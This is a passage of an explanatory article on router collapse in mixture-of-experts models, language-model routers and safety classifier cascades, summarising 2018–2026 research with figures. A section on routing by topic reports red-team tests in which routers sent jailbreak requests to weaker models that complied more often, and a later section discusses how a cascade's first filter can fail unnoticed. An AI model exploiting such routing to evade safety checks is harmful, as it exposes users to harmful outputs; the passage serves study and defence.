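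Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues (2019), in *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation*, call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem. At the start, every module is random, so the router can learn almost nothing from the rewards about which module to prefer. The router also chooses at random, so each module receives a random mix of inputs whose gradients can cancel out. Some of their networks never got past this stage and did no better than guessing.

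Collapse makes training more stable. Once the router always picks the same module, that module gets a steady supply of inputs and improves, and the layers after it no longer receive inputs that change with every routing decision. This adds to the feedback loop that joint training already creates. At that point, the chosen module is the best one available. To find a better arrangement, the router would have to keep choosing worse modules, with low rewards, until they had trained enough to perform as well.

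Rosenbaum and colleagues compared several training methods on CIFAR-100. In one design, a first router assigned each image to one of several further routers. With nearly every method, the entropy of the choices fell to zero within ten epochs (passes through the training data). Only Advantage learning and the Weighted Policy Learner, a method designed for settings where rewards change over time, avoided complete collapse. Accuracy still matched that of a network without routing, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the collapse.

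The methods ranked differently when each layer had its own router. Only Q-learning and Advantage learning improved with training while still using a variety of modules. Even they finished about 30 percent below routers that received the group labels, so avoiding collapse was not enough to route well. Advantage learning was the only method that avoided complete collapse in the first design and also learned while varying its choices in the second, though the experiments involved little tuning.

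A plausible reason is how each method handles old estimates. Suppose a router tries two modules early on, and each leads to a correct label 30 percent of the time. The router then uses the first module for a while, and that module's success rate rises to 50 percent, mostly because the rest of the network has improved. Q-learning, which estimates the reward that follows each choice, now compares 50 percent with an outdated 30. Advantage learning estimates how much better each module is than the router's average at the time. That difference is roughly zero for both modules, so the router is less likely to abandon the second.

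Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018), in *Modular Networks*, used extra computation to get some counterfactual feedback. Their method stores a choice of modules for each training example, initially picked at random. Occasionally, it samples several new choices from the router and runs them all on the same example. For each choice, new or old, it multiplies the probability the modules assign to the correct answer by the probability the router assigns to that choice, and it keeps the choice with the highest product. Many gradient steps then train the modules on their assigned examples and train the router to predict the assignments.

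On a small language-modelling task with 15 modules, one active at a time, this method gave a perplexity of 229.7. REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method that learns only from the choice it made, gave 240.8, and a network with one fixed module gave 247.4. Kirsch and colleagues used no balancing loss, yet all the modules stayed in use. They checked this by tracking the entropy of the router's choice for a single input, which should be low, and the entropy of its choices averaged over a batch, which should be high. Both are low in a collapsed router. The method needs extra computation for every comparison, and it can still collapse if there are too few gradient steps between comparisons.

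### Comparing routes for the same token

Standard training of a mixture-of-experts language model includes no such comparisons, but researchers can make them afterwards. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, did this with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which picks eight of 128 experts per token. They took the model's correct solutions to 100 hard mathematics problems. For each token, they added random noise to the last layer's router scores to draw 32 alternative sets of eight experts from the 32 highest-scoring experts. Each alternative therefore used as much computation as the model's own route. They then recorded the probability of the solution's next token under each route.

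The table groups tokens by the average probability under the alternative routes. Confident tokens are above 90 percent, ambiguous ones are at 50 to 90 percent, and fragile ones are at most 50 percent. All figures are percentages.

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tokens | 78.7 | 14.3 | 6.9 |
| Model's own route was the best of the 33 | 51.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Model's own route was among the best ten | 80.5 | 26.5 | 36.7 |
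| Probability of the next token, own route | 99.6 | 77.9 | 40.2 |
| Probability of the next token, best route | 99.8 | 88.9 | 60.6 |

The choice of route hardly matters for confident tokens. For about 99 percent of fragile tokens, at least one alternative was better than the model's own route, and the best one raised the probability by 20.4 points. This gain was smaller in the first layer (11.4 points) and in a middle layer (12.8). In the last layers of three other models, it ranged from 11.8 to 24.9 points.

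These gaps overstate how much a better router could gain. The best of the 33 routes is picked using the known answer, and even random variation between routes would produce a best route well above the average. The model's own route is also the noise-free version of the alternatives, so it probably tends to rank near the middle. The results for fragile tokens fit this: the model's own route was the best 0.8 percent of the time and among the best ten 36.7 percent of the time, compared with 3 and 30 percent for a route ranked at random. Yoon and colleagues add that the token in the solution may itself have been sampled by luck, in which case a route that makes it more probable isn't necessarily better. The ranking does show that the router is poor at identifying which of its plausible routes suits a difficult token.

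They say this happens because the prediction error gives no gradient to the scores of experts that didn't run. Training can therefore shift weight among the eight experts that ran, but it never compares them with the others.

Balancing doesn't supply the missing information about unchosen experts. If a router gives two tokens identical probabilities, a neglected expert might still do well on the first and badly on the second. The Switch loss depends only on loads and probabilities, so it pushes both tokens towards that expert equally hard. A balancing bias likewise adds the same number to the expert's score for both tokens. Even Quantile Balancing uses scores from a router that never learned how the rejected experts would have done. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that balancing makes underused experts run more often, which gives the router some evidence about them. But that evidence comes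 only from whichever tokens switch, and training still tries just one route for each of them.

To test whether the router could learn to find better routes, they retrained only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001 percent of the model's parameters. For each difficult token, they sampled alternative routes and trained the router to prefer the best one over its own choice. Both this model and GPT-OSS-20B became slightly more likely to solve a competition mathematics problem in at least one of several attempts. Results within the layer were mixed. On the original solutions, the router's own route was the best for 1.9 percent of fragile tokens, up from 0.6 percent, but the average probability it gave the next token fell from 37.5 to 35.0 percent. The set of fragile tokens changed slightly with the router, so the two averages aren't strictly comparable. Retraining has so far recovered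 only a small part of the missed gains.

### RouterWorld and the agent tasks

Language models in a pool don't change with use, so the router's only problem is not knowing how well each one will do on a query. In *RouterWorld*, Li, Emelin and colleagues (2026) published a benchmark to measure how much this worsens the router's choices. They ran every model on every task, then hid most of the results. A router trained with full feedback gets every model's result on each query, while one trained with partial feedback gets the result of a single model chosen at random. The benchmark measures how long each model takes, and the best choice is the fastest one that succeeds.

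On single questions with seven models, partial feedback made most routers more accurate but much slower. The extreme case was Avenger, which groups similar queries and ranks the models within each group. As it collapsed onto the largest model, its accuracy rose from 45.9 to 89.1 percent, while the share of queries for which it picked the fastest correct model fell from 32.4 to 9.1 percent.

Missing feedback is only part of the explanation, because the training goal also changed. Avenger ranked models by correctness and speed when it had full feedback, but by correctness alone when it had partial feedback, and the largest model is correct most often. The random log held about 5,750 results for each model, including the time taken, so a method that also weighed speed would have had plenty of data.

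In the agent tasks, models do simulated household chores, shop online or operate office software over many steps. The first pool had three models, and a router that always chose the largest, Qwen3-235B, completed 68.0 percent of tasks. With partial feedback, two of the ten trained routers chose Qwen3-235B every time, and a third did so almost every time.

Li and colleagues call this collapse "rational". A stronger model plans better and needs fewer steps, so it can finish sooner even if each step is slow. In the household tasks, Qwen3-235B took a median of 18 steps and GPT-OSS-20B took 50. If the largest model is both the most reliable and the fastest to finish a task, a router should always choose it.

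Their own results don't support this for the benchmark as a whole. With the same partial feedback, the best router completed 78.5 percent of tasks and picked the fastest successful model for 57.4 percent, compared with 68.0 and 38.9 percent for always choosing Qwen3-235B. In a larger pool of six models, Qwen3-235B had the longest median time per task, 16.4 seconds. Dividing each model's median time by its success rate gives a rough time per finished task of 27 seconds for Qwen3-235B, 32 for GPT-OSS-20B and only 11 for Devstral-123B. The collapse of one router, BaRP, was plainly a mistake. Its scores matched those of always choosing Ministral-14B, the smallest of the six models, which completed 22.9 percent of tasks, compared with 41.6 percent for choosing at random.

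RouterWorld also has a mode closer to a live service, in which a router's choices in one round determine which results it can learn from in the next. Over five rounds, the scores of two standard routers, which combine correctness and speed, barely improved. BaRP, which samples its choices during training and so tries a wider range of models, improved from 0.294 to 0.320. One modest gain is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Li and colleagues' conclusion that the variety of observations matters more than their number.

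### One bad draw

A router can permanently stop using a good option after a single failure. Suppose model A succeeds on 60 percent of requests and model B on 80 percent, but the router starts with no estimate of either rate. It tries each model once, then always picks the one with the higher average so far. If A succeeds on its first request and B fails, B's average is zero. A's average will drift down towards 60 percent, but it can never reach zero because it includes a success. The router therefore never calls B again, and B's average never changes. The chance of this start is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 percent, and it leads to about 200 fewer successes per 1,000 requests than always calling B.

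If the router instead picks a model at random for 5 percent of requests, B gets half of those, or 25 in every 1,000. If four of B's next five attempts succeed, its average rises to four out of six, or 67 percent, and the router switches to B. Those five attempts take about 200 requests. The expected total over the first 1,000 requests is then about 757 successes, compared with 600 if the router had stayed with A and 800 if it had used B throughout.

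The random choices continue after the switch, so 25 requests in every 1,000 still go to the worse model, losing about 5 successes. Without random choices, the expected loss from the bad start alone is 12 percent of 200, or 24 successes, so they are worth making here. They are more harmful when a wrong choice does serious damage, or when the options are still learning, since every random choice then also trains a module on an input that may not suit it. Rosenbaum and colleagues tried shrinking the modules' updates after random choices, but this made little difference to accuracy.

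Rare kinds of request are harder to cover. A router that keeps separate averages for Korean legal questions has to learn them from those questions alone. If they make up 1 percent of traffic, the same 5 percent of random choices sends B only one such question in every 4,000 requests, so five attempts take about 20,000 requests. Choosing at random more often for rare requests shortens the wait and also makes random routing more useful as an audit of safety evaluators.

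## Language model routers that drift to the most expensive model

A router can collapse even when its training data includes every option's result on every input. Benchmarks for language model routing provide this full feedback, yet many routers trained on them send almost every query to the most expensive model once the budget allows it. Researchers revised their explanation of this drift in 2026. Other work that year suggests that even a much better router would often gain little.

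### Choosing the best model within a budget

A budgeted router works in three steps. It predicts how well each model would answer the query, drops the models whose predicted cost is over the budget, and picks the remaining model with the highest predicted quality. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia:

| Model | Cost (cents) | Predicted quality | Real answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.93 | Correct |
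| Medium | 0.2 | 0.95 | Correct |
| Large | 2 | 0.97 | Correct |

The router picks the small model with a budget of 0.1 cents, the medium model with 1 cent, and the large model with 5 cents. All three models answer "Canberra", so spending more doesn't improve the answer.

Lai and colleagues measured this behaviour on RouterBench, a 2024 collection of queries with stored results and costs for 11 models. As they raised the budget, several routers sent nearly 100 percent of queries to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model. An oracle router that broke ties by cost sent it fewer than 20 percent. The models in RouterBench are old, so these percentages are weak evidence about a pool of current ones. But the same tendency appeared on MMR-Bench, whose questions include images, and on RouterEval, which has a larger pool of models.

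Part of the gap comes from the comparison itself. The oracle is given every result in advance and picks the cheaper of two equally good models. The router doesn't have those results, and its rule treats the budget as a limit, with no reward for spending less. If only quality counts and a router can't predict whether the small model will succeed, choosing the model that is best on average is sensible. That choice is wasteful only if saving money also matters, but saving money is usually why people use a router.

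Lai and colleagues define "quality-preserving overpayment" as choosing a model that is as good as any within the budget when a cheaper one would have been equally good. Its frequency is a product of two factors:

$$\Pr(\text{overpayment}) = \Pr(\text{opportunity}) \times \Pr(\text{overpayment} \mid \text{opportunity})$$

A router can waste money when the affordable models tied for best on a query differ in price. This was true of 94.7 percent of queries on RouterBench, 93.2 percent on MMR-Bench and 97.0 percent on RouterEval, three benchmarks where most answers are either right or wrong. MixInstruct grades answers on a continuous scale, and the figure there was 14.2 percent when Lai and colleagues treated scores within 0.005 of each other as equal. A router with an equally strong preference for expensive models can therefore waste much less on MixInstruct.

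### From flipped near-ties to a lasting preference

The first version of this work, *When Routing Collapses* (Lai and Ye, February 2026), attributed the collapse to small prediction errors. Routers learn to predict a score for each model, but the decision depends only on which score is highest. When two models are nearly tied, a tiny error can reverse their order. In the example above, an error of 0.03 in the large model's score would be enough to change the choice. Moslem and Kelleher repeat this explanation in their survey.

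Near-ties explain why the router's choice is fragile, but not why it keeps choosing the expensive model. If errors raise and lower scores equally often, they should favour the cheap model as often as the expensive one. With 11 tied models, each would be chosen about 9 percent of the time, so a higher budget would spread queries across more models instead of sending more of them to GPT-4.

The revised version, retitled *When LLM Routers Overpay*, therefore splits model i's score for a query $x$ into two parts:

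$$S_i(x) = \bar{S}_i + r_i(x)$$

The first part, $\bar{S}_i$, is the model's average score over all queries. The second, $r_i(x)$, is a residual that depends on the query and averages zero. Take an expensive model and a cheap one that would do equally well on some set of queries. If their average scores are equal and the difference between their residuals is symmetric around zero, the router picks each model half the time. If the expensive model has a higher average, the router picks it more than half the time. For instance, with averages of 0.85 and 0.80 and a normally distributed residual difference with a standard deviation of 0.06, the router picks the expensive model about 80 percent of the time. Raising the budget makes the preferred model eligible for selection but doesn't create the preference.

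Lai and colleagues tested the idea with artificial scores so they could control the errors. In the first condition, they added only symmetric noise. In the second, they also gave each model a small constant bonus that reflected its average quality on the training data. In the third, they randomly shuffled the bonuses among the models 200 times. The table shows how often the more expensive model won, as a percentage.

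| Condition | RouterBench | MMR-Bench | MixInstruct | RouterEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric noise | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.6 | 50.0 |
| Bonus for stronger models | 79.3 | 78.1 | 73.9 | 68.4 |
| Shuffled bonuses | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.2 | 50.1 |

Noise alone gave no direction. Constant bonuses did, but only when the stronger models received the larger ones.

This shows that a lasting preference is enough to cause the drift, but real routers might drift for another reason. Lai and colleagues therefore took four trained routers and let each choose using only the average scores, then only the residuals. The regression router predicts each model's quality. The nearest-neighbour router averages how each model did on similar training queries. The ranking router learns which of two models does better, and the classification router predicts the best model.

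| Router | Full score | Average only | Residual only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 97.6 | 98.6 | 46.0 |
| Nearest-neighbour | 78.8 | 94.8 | 47.7 |
| Ranking | 81.6 | 92.6 | 49.4 |
| Classification | 53.0 | 56.6 | 48.4 |

Removing the average eliminates the first three routers' preference for expensive models, and keeping only the average strengthens it. The classification router hardly prefers expensive models.

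How a model's average performance affects its score depends on the type of router. A regression router that learns little from a query minimises its squared error by predicting each model's overall success rate. A nearest-neighbour router that averages over many neighbours does something similar, and larger neighbourhoods strengthened the preference. A ranking router trained only on differences in quality learns nothing from ties, so it mostly learns which models are stronger overall. A classification router needs one winner per query, so its preference depends on how its developers break ties.

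Several other explanations failed. Routers tested on their own training queries still overused the strongest model, so poor generalisation can't be the main cause. Giving all models' scores the same variance left the preference at 80.5 percent or more in the first three routers. Replacing predicted costs with true ones had little effect, except a modest one on MMR-Bench. The revised explanation is much better supported than the first, although near-ties still matter because a small preference can decide them.

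Lai and colleagues also tested Jev 1.14, a commercial decision model, without training it for routing. For each query, they gave it the results of 32 similar past queries. On RouterBench, when Jev picked a model that was as good as any other, a cheaper one was equally good 97.7 percent of the time. This is weak evidence about what such models do by default, because the researchers instructed Jev to judge by expected quality and not to optimise cost.

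However, including costs in the instructions doesn't necessarily help. In *LLMs Can Predict Failure Risk* (2026), language models chose which of several collaboration protocols, each with a different cost, to use on a reasoning problem. With gpt-oss-120b as the router, the system solved 73.8 percent of problems and used 71,300 tokens on average. When the prompt also listed the protocols' costs and gave examples, it solved 78.3 percent but used 88,600 tokens. Some Llama and Gemma routers solved even more problems, but they chose a needlessly expensive protocol on 63 to 71 percent of problems and one that was too cheap on only 6 to 11 percent.

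### EquiRouter and its ranking loss

One possible fix is to subtract each model's average score from its scores. Lai and colleagues found that this often lowers quality, since a model's average strength is useful when the query provides little other information. Their router, EquiRouter, keeps the average and uses cost only to break ties.

For each training query, EquiRouter's loss uses a set $\mathcal{P}$ of ordered pairs (i, j) in which model i should rank above model j. A pair belongs to the set if model i's answer is better by more than a tolerance $\delta$, or if the two answers are within $\delta$ of each other and model i is cheaper. With $s_i$ for model i's score, the loss is

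$$L = \frac{\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}} w_{ij}\,\ln\!\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big)}{\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{P}} w_{ij}}$$

The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 for pairs that differ in quality and $\rho$ for pairs that differ only in cost. Suppose the small and large models are correct, with scores of 1.0 and 1.5, and the medium model is wrong, with a score of 0. Both correct models should outrank the medium one, and they do, so those pairs contribute 0.31 and 0.20. The small model should also outrank the large one because it is cheaper, but it doesn't, so that pair contributes 0.97 before weighting. With $\rho$ = 0.1, the weighted average loss is (0.31 + 0.20 + 0.097)/2.1 = 0.29. Training then narrows the gap between the two correct models without pushing either below the wrong one. If every model is wrong, all the pairs are cost pairs, so the loss favours the cheapest model.

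The training objective also includes the squared error in predicting quality. EquiRouter combines the query's representation with a learned vector for each model, so the same query can have different representations for different candidates.

Lai and colleagues measured the cost for a router to match the strongest single model's quality, as a percentage of the cost of always using that model. MixInstruct and RouterEval lack reliable prices, so the costs for those two are estimates based on model size.

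| Benchmark | Best rival | EquiRouter | Reduction | EquiRouter without the cost tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 97.52 | 89.14 | 8.6 percent | 89.32 |
| MMR-Bench | 98.95 | 87.84 | 11.2 percent | 88.79 |
| MixInstruct | 96.50 | 95.22 | 1.3 percent | 96.72 |
| RouterEval | 87.21 | 77.78 | 10.8 percent | 78.78 |

The last column shows that the cost tie-break contributed little. Without it, EquiRouter still beat its best rival by 8.4 percent on RouterBench and 9.7 percent on RouterEval. Most of the gain seems to come from ranking models by quality and from the model-specific representation. The results support EquiRouter's design but provide less evidence on whether cost ties are the main problem to fix.

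The measure is also very sensitive to small differences in quality. On RouterBench, the target score was about 80.54 percent, judging by the routers that just reached or just missed it. EquiRouter peaked at 80.55. The nearest-neighbour router peaked at 80.49, so it received no cost figure, even though few users would notice a difference of 0.06 points.

The ranking of methods also changed with the amount of training data. The main tests used 40 percent of each benchmark for training. With 60 percent, two rivals cost less than EquiRouter on RouterBench, the better one at 88.67 percent against EquiRouter's 91.94 percent. The February version had reported a larger saving on RouterBench, about 17 percent over the strongest earlier router. EquiRouter is probably a modest improvement over most rivals, but the exact percentages are not very reliable.

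### Collapse onto the cheapest model

Routers can also drift toward the cheapest model. The routers in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* almost always picked Gemma-4-E2B, the smallest of four models. Their training label for each query was the cheapest model that gave a fully correct answer. That was the smallest model for 79.3 percent of queries, and the next three for 10.0, 6.5 and 4.2 percent.

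A classifier that picks the most probable label needs strong evidence to overcome such a majority. A query has to be about eight times as typical of the second model's queries as of the smallest model's before the second label becomes more probable. For the largest model, it has to be about nineteen times as typical. Three routers, including a fine-tuned language model, came within 0.1 points of the accuracy of always answering "smallest". Replacing the features with random numbers gave the same 79.3 percent, and so did shuffling the labels. (That this equals the 79.3 percent in the experiment by Lai and colleagues is a coincidence.)

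A classifier that gave the four labels equal total weight used all four models, but its accuracy fell to 41.6 percent. It correctly identified 47.1, 13.3, 9.3 and 54.8 percent of each model's queries, from smallest to largest, for an average of 31 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Reweighting prevents the collapse, but it can't make up for features that contain little information about which model a query needs.

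The reported gap between the collapsed router and the best achievable accuracy is 7.9 points on Alpaca (everyday instructions), 28 on MMLU and 44 on MedQA (medical exam questions). The Alpaca figure is probably too low. The smallest model fully solves only 66.4 percent of those queries, so a router that nearly always picks it can't solve the reported 78.7 percent. The 78.7 percent looks like the share of labels the router predicted correctly. An oracle router would solve 86.6 percent, which makes the gap about 20 points. On MMLU and MedQA, the gaps are measured against the largest model's accuracy, so always calling that model would close them, but the median response time would be more than six times as long.

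Both kinds of collapse occur because a router that can't tell queries apart defaults to whichever model is best on average according to its training target. If the target is quality alone, that is usually the strongest model, as it was for the Avenger router in RouterWorld. If the target is the cheapest model that succeeds, and most queries are easy, the router defaults to the cheapest model. Which model it collapses to therefore depends largely on how the training labels treat models that do equally well.

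### How much a better router could gain

Collapse matters only if a better router could do more with the same models. In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, using the same data and query representations. When only accuracy counted, the top five methods on each benchmark were within 0.22 points of one another on average, but the best routers were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle. A simple nearest-neighbour router averaged 76.95 percent and EquiRouter 76.79, compared with 77.01 for the best method. The leading methods clustered about as closely when cost was also counted.

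Some pairs of leading routers picked different models for up to 70 percent of queries, but each router gained about as many correct answers from these differences as it lost. On many of those queries, both models were probably right or both wrong.

Lu and colleagues attribute the plateau to routers learning how strong each model is on average, which agrees with the score decomposition by Lai and colleagues. They called a query hard if at most three models, or 30 percent of a larger pool, could answer it correctly. Routers chose nearly the same mix of models for hard queries as for all queries, although the models that could answer the hard ones were more varied. Hard queries were a minority on every benchmark but accounted for 53 to 81 percent of the gap between the routers and the oracle.

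Lu and colleagues increased the training set from about 23,000 to 302,000 queries, used a larger network to represent the queries, and fine-tuned that network for routing. These changes raised accuracy by only 1.24 points on average over eight routers, which left them 13.3 points below the oracle. A nearest-neighbour router with the same extra data and larger network, but no fine-tuning, matched their average.

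Some of the remaining gap may be luck that no router could predict. Language models usually sample their answers, so the same model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. If two models each solve a certain problem half the time, a router that picks either one succeeds 50 percent of the time. An oracle that uses one recorded answer per model succeeds whenever either answer is correct, which happens 75 percent of the time.

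To check how much of the gap came from luck, Lu and colleagues drew ten answers per model on one benchmark and counted a model as correct on a question if most of its answers were correct. The oracle's accuracy fell only from 82.7 to 81.7 percent, so luck was a small part of the gap on that benchmark. However, a majority count treats a model that succeeds six times in ten as if it always succeeded.

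The possible gain from routing depends heavily on the pool and the task, and it can be much smaller when the pool contains a strong, cheap model. Chen (2026), in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, drew 30 answers from each of three models for each of 500 competition mathematics problems. Always calling the smallest model, Nemotron Nano 9B, gave 96.13 percent accuracy. Picking the model with the highest measured success rate on each problem gave 97.40 percent, a gain of 1.27 points that benefits from hindsight. An oracle based on a single answer per model would have scored from 97.4 to 98.6 percent, depending on which answers the benchmark recorded. These problems are almost too easy for the two reasoning models in the pool, so routing may still help on harder work.

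### Commercial routers against random choice

A random choice between two models is a surprisingly strong baseline. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, October 2026) compared six commercial routers, in 14 settings, with a router that picked randomly between Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5, with the odds set so that it cost the same as the commercial one. The 800 test queries covered coding, mathematics, office work and five other categories.

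| Router | Best setting (points relative to random) | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM Semantic Router | −1.0 | (one setting) |
| Nadir | −1.4 | −1.8 |
| OpenRouter | −2.0 | −8.8 |
| Azure | −2.2 | −8.4 |
| Not Diamond | −4.1 | −8.8 |
| Orca | −10.5 | (one setting) |

No commercial router beat random choice. Only the vLLM router came within the margin of error, and it had the advantage of being trained on data from the same benchmarks. The random router also had an advantage, because Wang, White and colleagues chose its two models after measuring 26. But even when they limited the random router to models that the commercial router could also use, no commercial router did better.

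Much of this is due to the two models. Gemini 3.7 Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate than Opus 5 and cost 96 percent less. If Opus costs 100 units per query, a random router that uses it for a quarter of queries costs 28 units per query and loses 1.2 points on average compared with Opus alone. A better router can recover those 1.2 points, but it can beat Opus alone only if it finds queries that Gemini answers correctly and Opus doesn't. Wang, White and colleagues found little specialisation of this kind among the models they tested.

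They also found that the commercial routers were at most slightly more likely to send harder queries to stronger models. On a scale where 1 means that harder queries always go to stronger models and 0 means no relationship, no router scored above 0.20.

The usual way of judging routers, by accuracy for a given cost, gives them little reason to do better on this scale. Wang, White and colleagues explain this with the Rasch model, a standard model of test results. It sets the probability that a model with ability $\theta$ solves a query of difficulty $d$ to $\sigma(\theta - d)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The gain from using a strong model instead of a weak one is then

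$$\sigma(\theta_{\text{strong}} - d) - \sigma(\theta_{\text{weak}} - d)$$

If the expensive model has an ability of 2 and the cheap model has an ability of 0, using the expensive model raises the chance of success by 46 percentage points at difficulty 1. The gain is only 4 points at difficulty 5, where both models usually fail, and at difficulty −3, where both usually succeed. A router that maximises accuracy on a budget should therefore give the hardest queries to the cheap model. EquiRouter's loss has the same effect on queries that no model can solve.

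Costs also vary with the length of the answer, so it is cheap to use a stronger model for short answers. In a test with Opus 5 and the much weaker gpt-oss-20b, Wang, White and colleagues sent Opus the fifth of queries with the shortest expected answers. This cost 1.5 percent as much as sending it the hardest fifth, and accuracy was only 1.6 points lower, even though queries with longer answers tended to be harder. Routers can score well by using the strong model where it is cheap, even if those queries are fairly easy.

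Wang, White and colleagues argue that users would want the stronger model to try the hardest queries even when it will probably fail. They propose a different evaluation that rewards this routing, and acknowledge that this is a value judgment. That judgment seems reasonable when a partly correct answer is useful, but harder to justify when only a fully correct answer counts.

They then built a router that predicts difficulty from the internal activations of a language model and sends queries above a threshold to Opus. The router responded to difficulty, even among queries from the same benchmark, but its accuracy was 0.2 to 0.7 points below that of random choice at three budgets, which is within the margin of error. Even perfect knowledge of difficulty wouldn't have justified a larger pool, since the best pool of any size beat the best pair by at most one point. The study covers only single-turn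 English queries with one answer per model, so models may differ more in long tasks or other languages.

In this pool, which model a router collapses to matters far more than whether it collapses. Always choosing Opus would cost about 25 times as much as always choosing Gemini, for 1.6 more points of accuracy. Among the Gemma models, however, always choosing the smallest one lost about 40 points on medical questions. Before trying to fix a collapsed router, a developer should compare it with each single model and with random mixtures of the best two.

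### Routing by topic and jailbreak attempts

Most of the commercial routers used more than one model, but they tended to send nearly all the queries from a given benchmark to the same one, regardless of difficulty. A router that does this can have fairly balanced loads and still ignore most of the differences between queries.

Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, found the same pattern when they tested routers on deliberately easy queries. Three open-source routers, trained on people's preferences between models' answers, sent 92 to 100 percent of simple programming tasks to GPT-4o, although the weaker model could do them equally well. They more often sent writing tasks to the weaker model. Adding words related to mathematics or programming to queries on other topics usually made the routers send them to GPT-4o. Two commercial routers on Amazon Bedrock sent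 far fewer simple programming tasks to their stronger models, but still sent most of the simple mathematics there.

Sorting by topic had a more serious effect on jailbreak attempts, which are requests designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. Two of the three open-source routers sent nearly all of these requests to the weaker model, and the third sent about half. The weaker model was much more likely to comply. One commercial router sent most of the requests to its stronger model, while the other sent most to its weaker one. The test used only 50 harmful requests and models that are now old, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is today.

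Kassem and colleagues suspect the router's training data is the cause, because most of the harmful requests that went to the weaker model closely resembled training examples. They didn't retrain a router to confirm this. Another possible reason is that people often dislike refusals, so preference data may favour the model that complies. A router that compares only answer quality and cost doesn't account for which model is harder to misuse. Testing each model separately won't reveal the problem, because the system's safety depends on which model receives the harmful requests.

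## Safety classifiers arranged in a cascade

Nearly all requests to a public language model are harmless, so running a large safety classifier on each one is mostly wasted work. A safety cascade runs a small classifier on every exchange (a user's request and the model's response) and passes only some of them on to a large one. The two classifiers should therefore have very unequal loads. This makes collapse hard to notice, because a first stage that no longer passes on harmful exchanges can look almost the same as one that works.

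### Deferral rules and how they fail

At each stage of a cascade, a deferral rule determines whether to return the current answer or pass the input to the next model. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, trace the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, applied it to commercial language models. They trained a small network to score each answer and passed the input to the next model if the score fell below a threshold. They also optimised the thresholds and the order of the models. The cascade matched the best single model at up to 98 percent lower cost, though *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that the saving in one of *FrugalGPT*'s detailed case studies was 80 percent.

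A cascade can degenerate by passing on every input or none. Rabanser and colleagues illustrate this with a small model that costs a fifth as much as the large one. If the small model defers on every input, the system is as accurate as the large model but costs 1.2 times as much, since both models run. If it never defers, the system costs 0.2 times as much as the large model but is only as accurate as the small one. A cascade can also pass on a moderate share of inputs and gain nothing, if the small model would have got those inputs right.

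Many deferral rules use the small model's confidence in its answer. A calibrated model is right on, for example, 90 percent of the inputs for which its confidence is 90 percent. If the rule sends every input with confidence below 90 percent to the next model, an overconfident model whose confidence is always above 95 percent sends nothing on, and an underconfident one whose confidence never exceeds 85 percent sends everything on. Moving the threshold fixes both cases, but only if wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones.

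Small changes to a threshold can also shift a lot of traffic. In *GLiNER Guard* (2026), a safety classifier with 147 million parameters defers to one with 8 billion. With a threshold of 0.95, it passed on 43 percent of user prompts, and with 0.99 it passed on 62 percent. The F1 score rose from 77.4 to 81.1. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, and recall, the share of harmful items that the classifier flags.)

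*UCCI* (2026) notes that language models' raw token probabilities are often miscalibrated, so it helps to calibrate them first. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) tested this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that deferred to a 70-billion-parameter one. On all five language datasets, calibrated confidence gave higher accuracy than raw confidence for the same share of deferred queries. Calibration made little difference for an image classifier that was already well calibrated.

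### Training the small model to know when to defer

Rabanser and colleagues went further and fine-tuned the small model so that its confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones. Their loss, called Gatekeeper, treats the two differently:

$$L = \frac{\alpha}{N} \sum_{i \text{ right}} -\ln p_i(y_i) \;+\; \frac{1-\alpha}{N} \sum_{i \text{ wrong}} \text{KL}(p_i \,\|\, U)$$

Here $p_i(y_i)$ is the probability that the model gives the correct answer on example $i$, and $U$ is the distribution that gives every answer the same probability. KL measures how far the model's probabilities are from $U$. Suppose the model gives four answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If the first answer is right, the example contributes 0.36 before weighting, and training raises its probability above 0.7. If the first answer is wrong, the example contributes 0.45, and training pushes all four probabilities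 towards 0.25.

Gatekeeper scores a cascade by how much of the possible gain over random deferral it achieves, averaged over all deferral rates. A score of 0 is no better than random, and 1 is ideal. When a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters deferred to one with 7 billion, the best Gatekeeper models scored about 7 times as high as the untuned model on an easy set of school science questions and 10 times as high on a harder set. Because the score can't exceed 1, the untuned model's confidence had achieved at most a tenth of the possible gain on the harder set. Instructing the model to be less confident or to answer "N" when unsure did not reliably help.

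A low $\alpha$ gave the best separation but made the small model less accurate, because it partly unlearned the harder inputs. At $\alpha = 0$, a model could reduce the loss to zero by giving every answer equal probability on every input, and a confidence threshold would then send every input to the large model. Rabanser and colleagues assume that the large model is right whenever the small one is, which doesn't hold for the safety classifiers below.

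### Why accuracy can't reveal collapse

Suppose that 1,000 of a million exchanges, or 0.1 percent, are harmful. A first filter passes on 980 of the harmful exchanges (98 percent) and 49,950 of the benign ones (5 percent). The second stage therefore receives 50,930 exchanges, of which 1.9 percent are harmful. If the filter uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the second stage uses 50, the cascade uses 1 + 0.0509 × 50, or about 3.5 units per exchange on average, compared with 50 for running the second stage on everything.

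The table compares this filter with the two degenerate ones. In its last column, "pass on" counts as a verdict of harmful and "keep" as a verdict of harmless.

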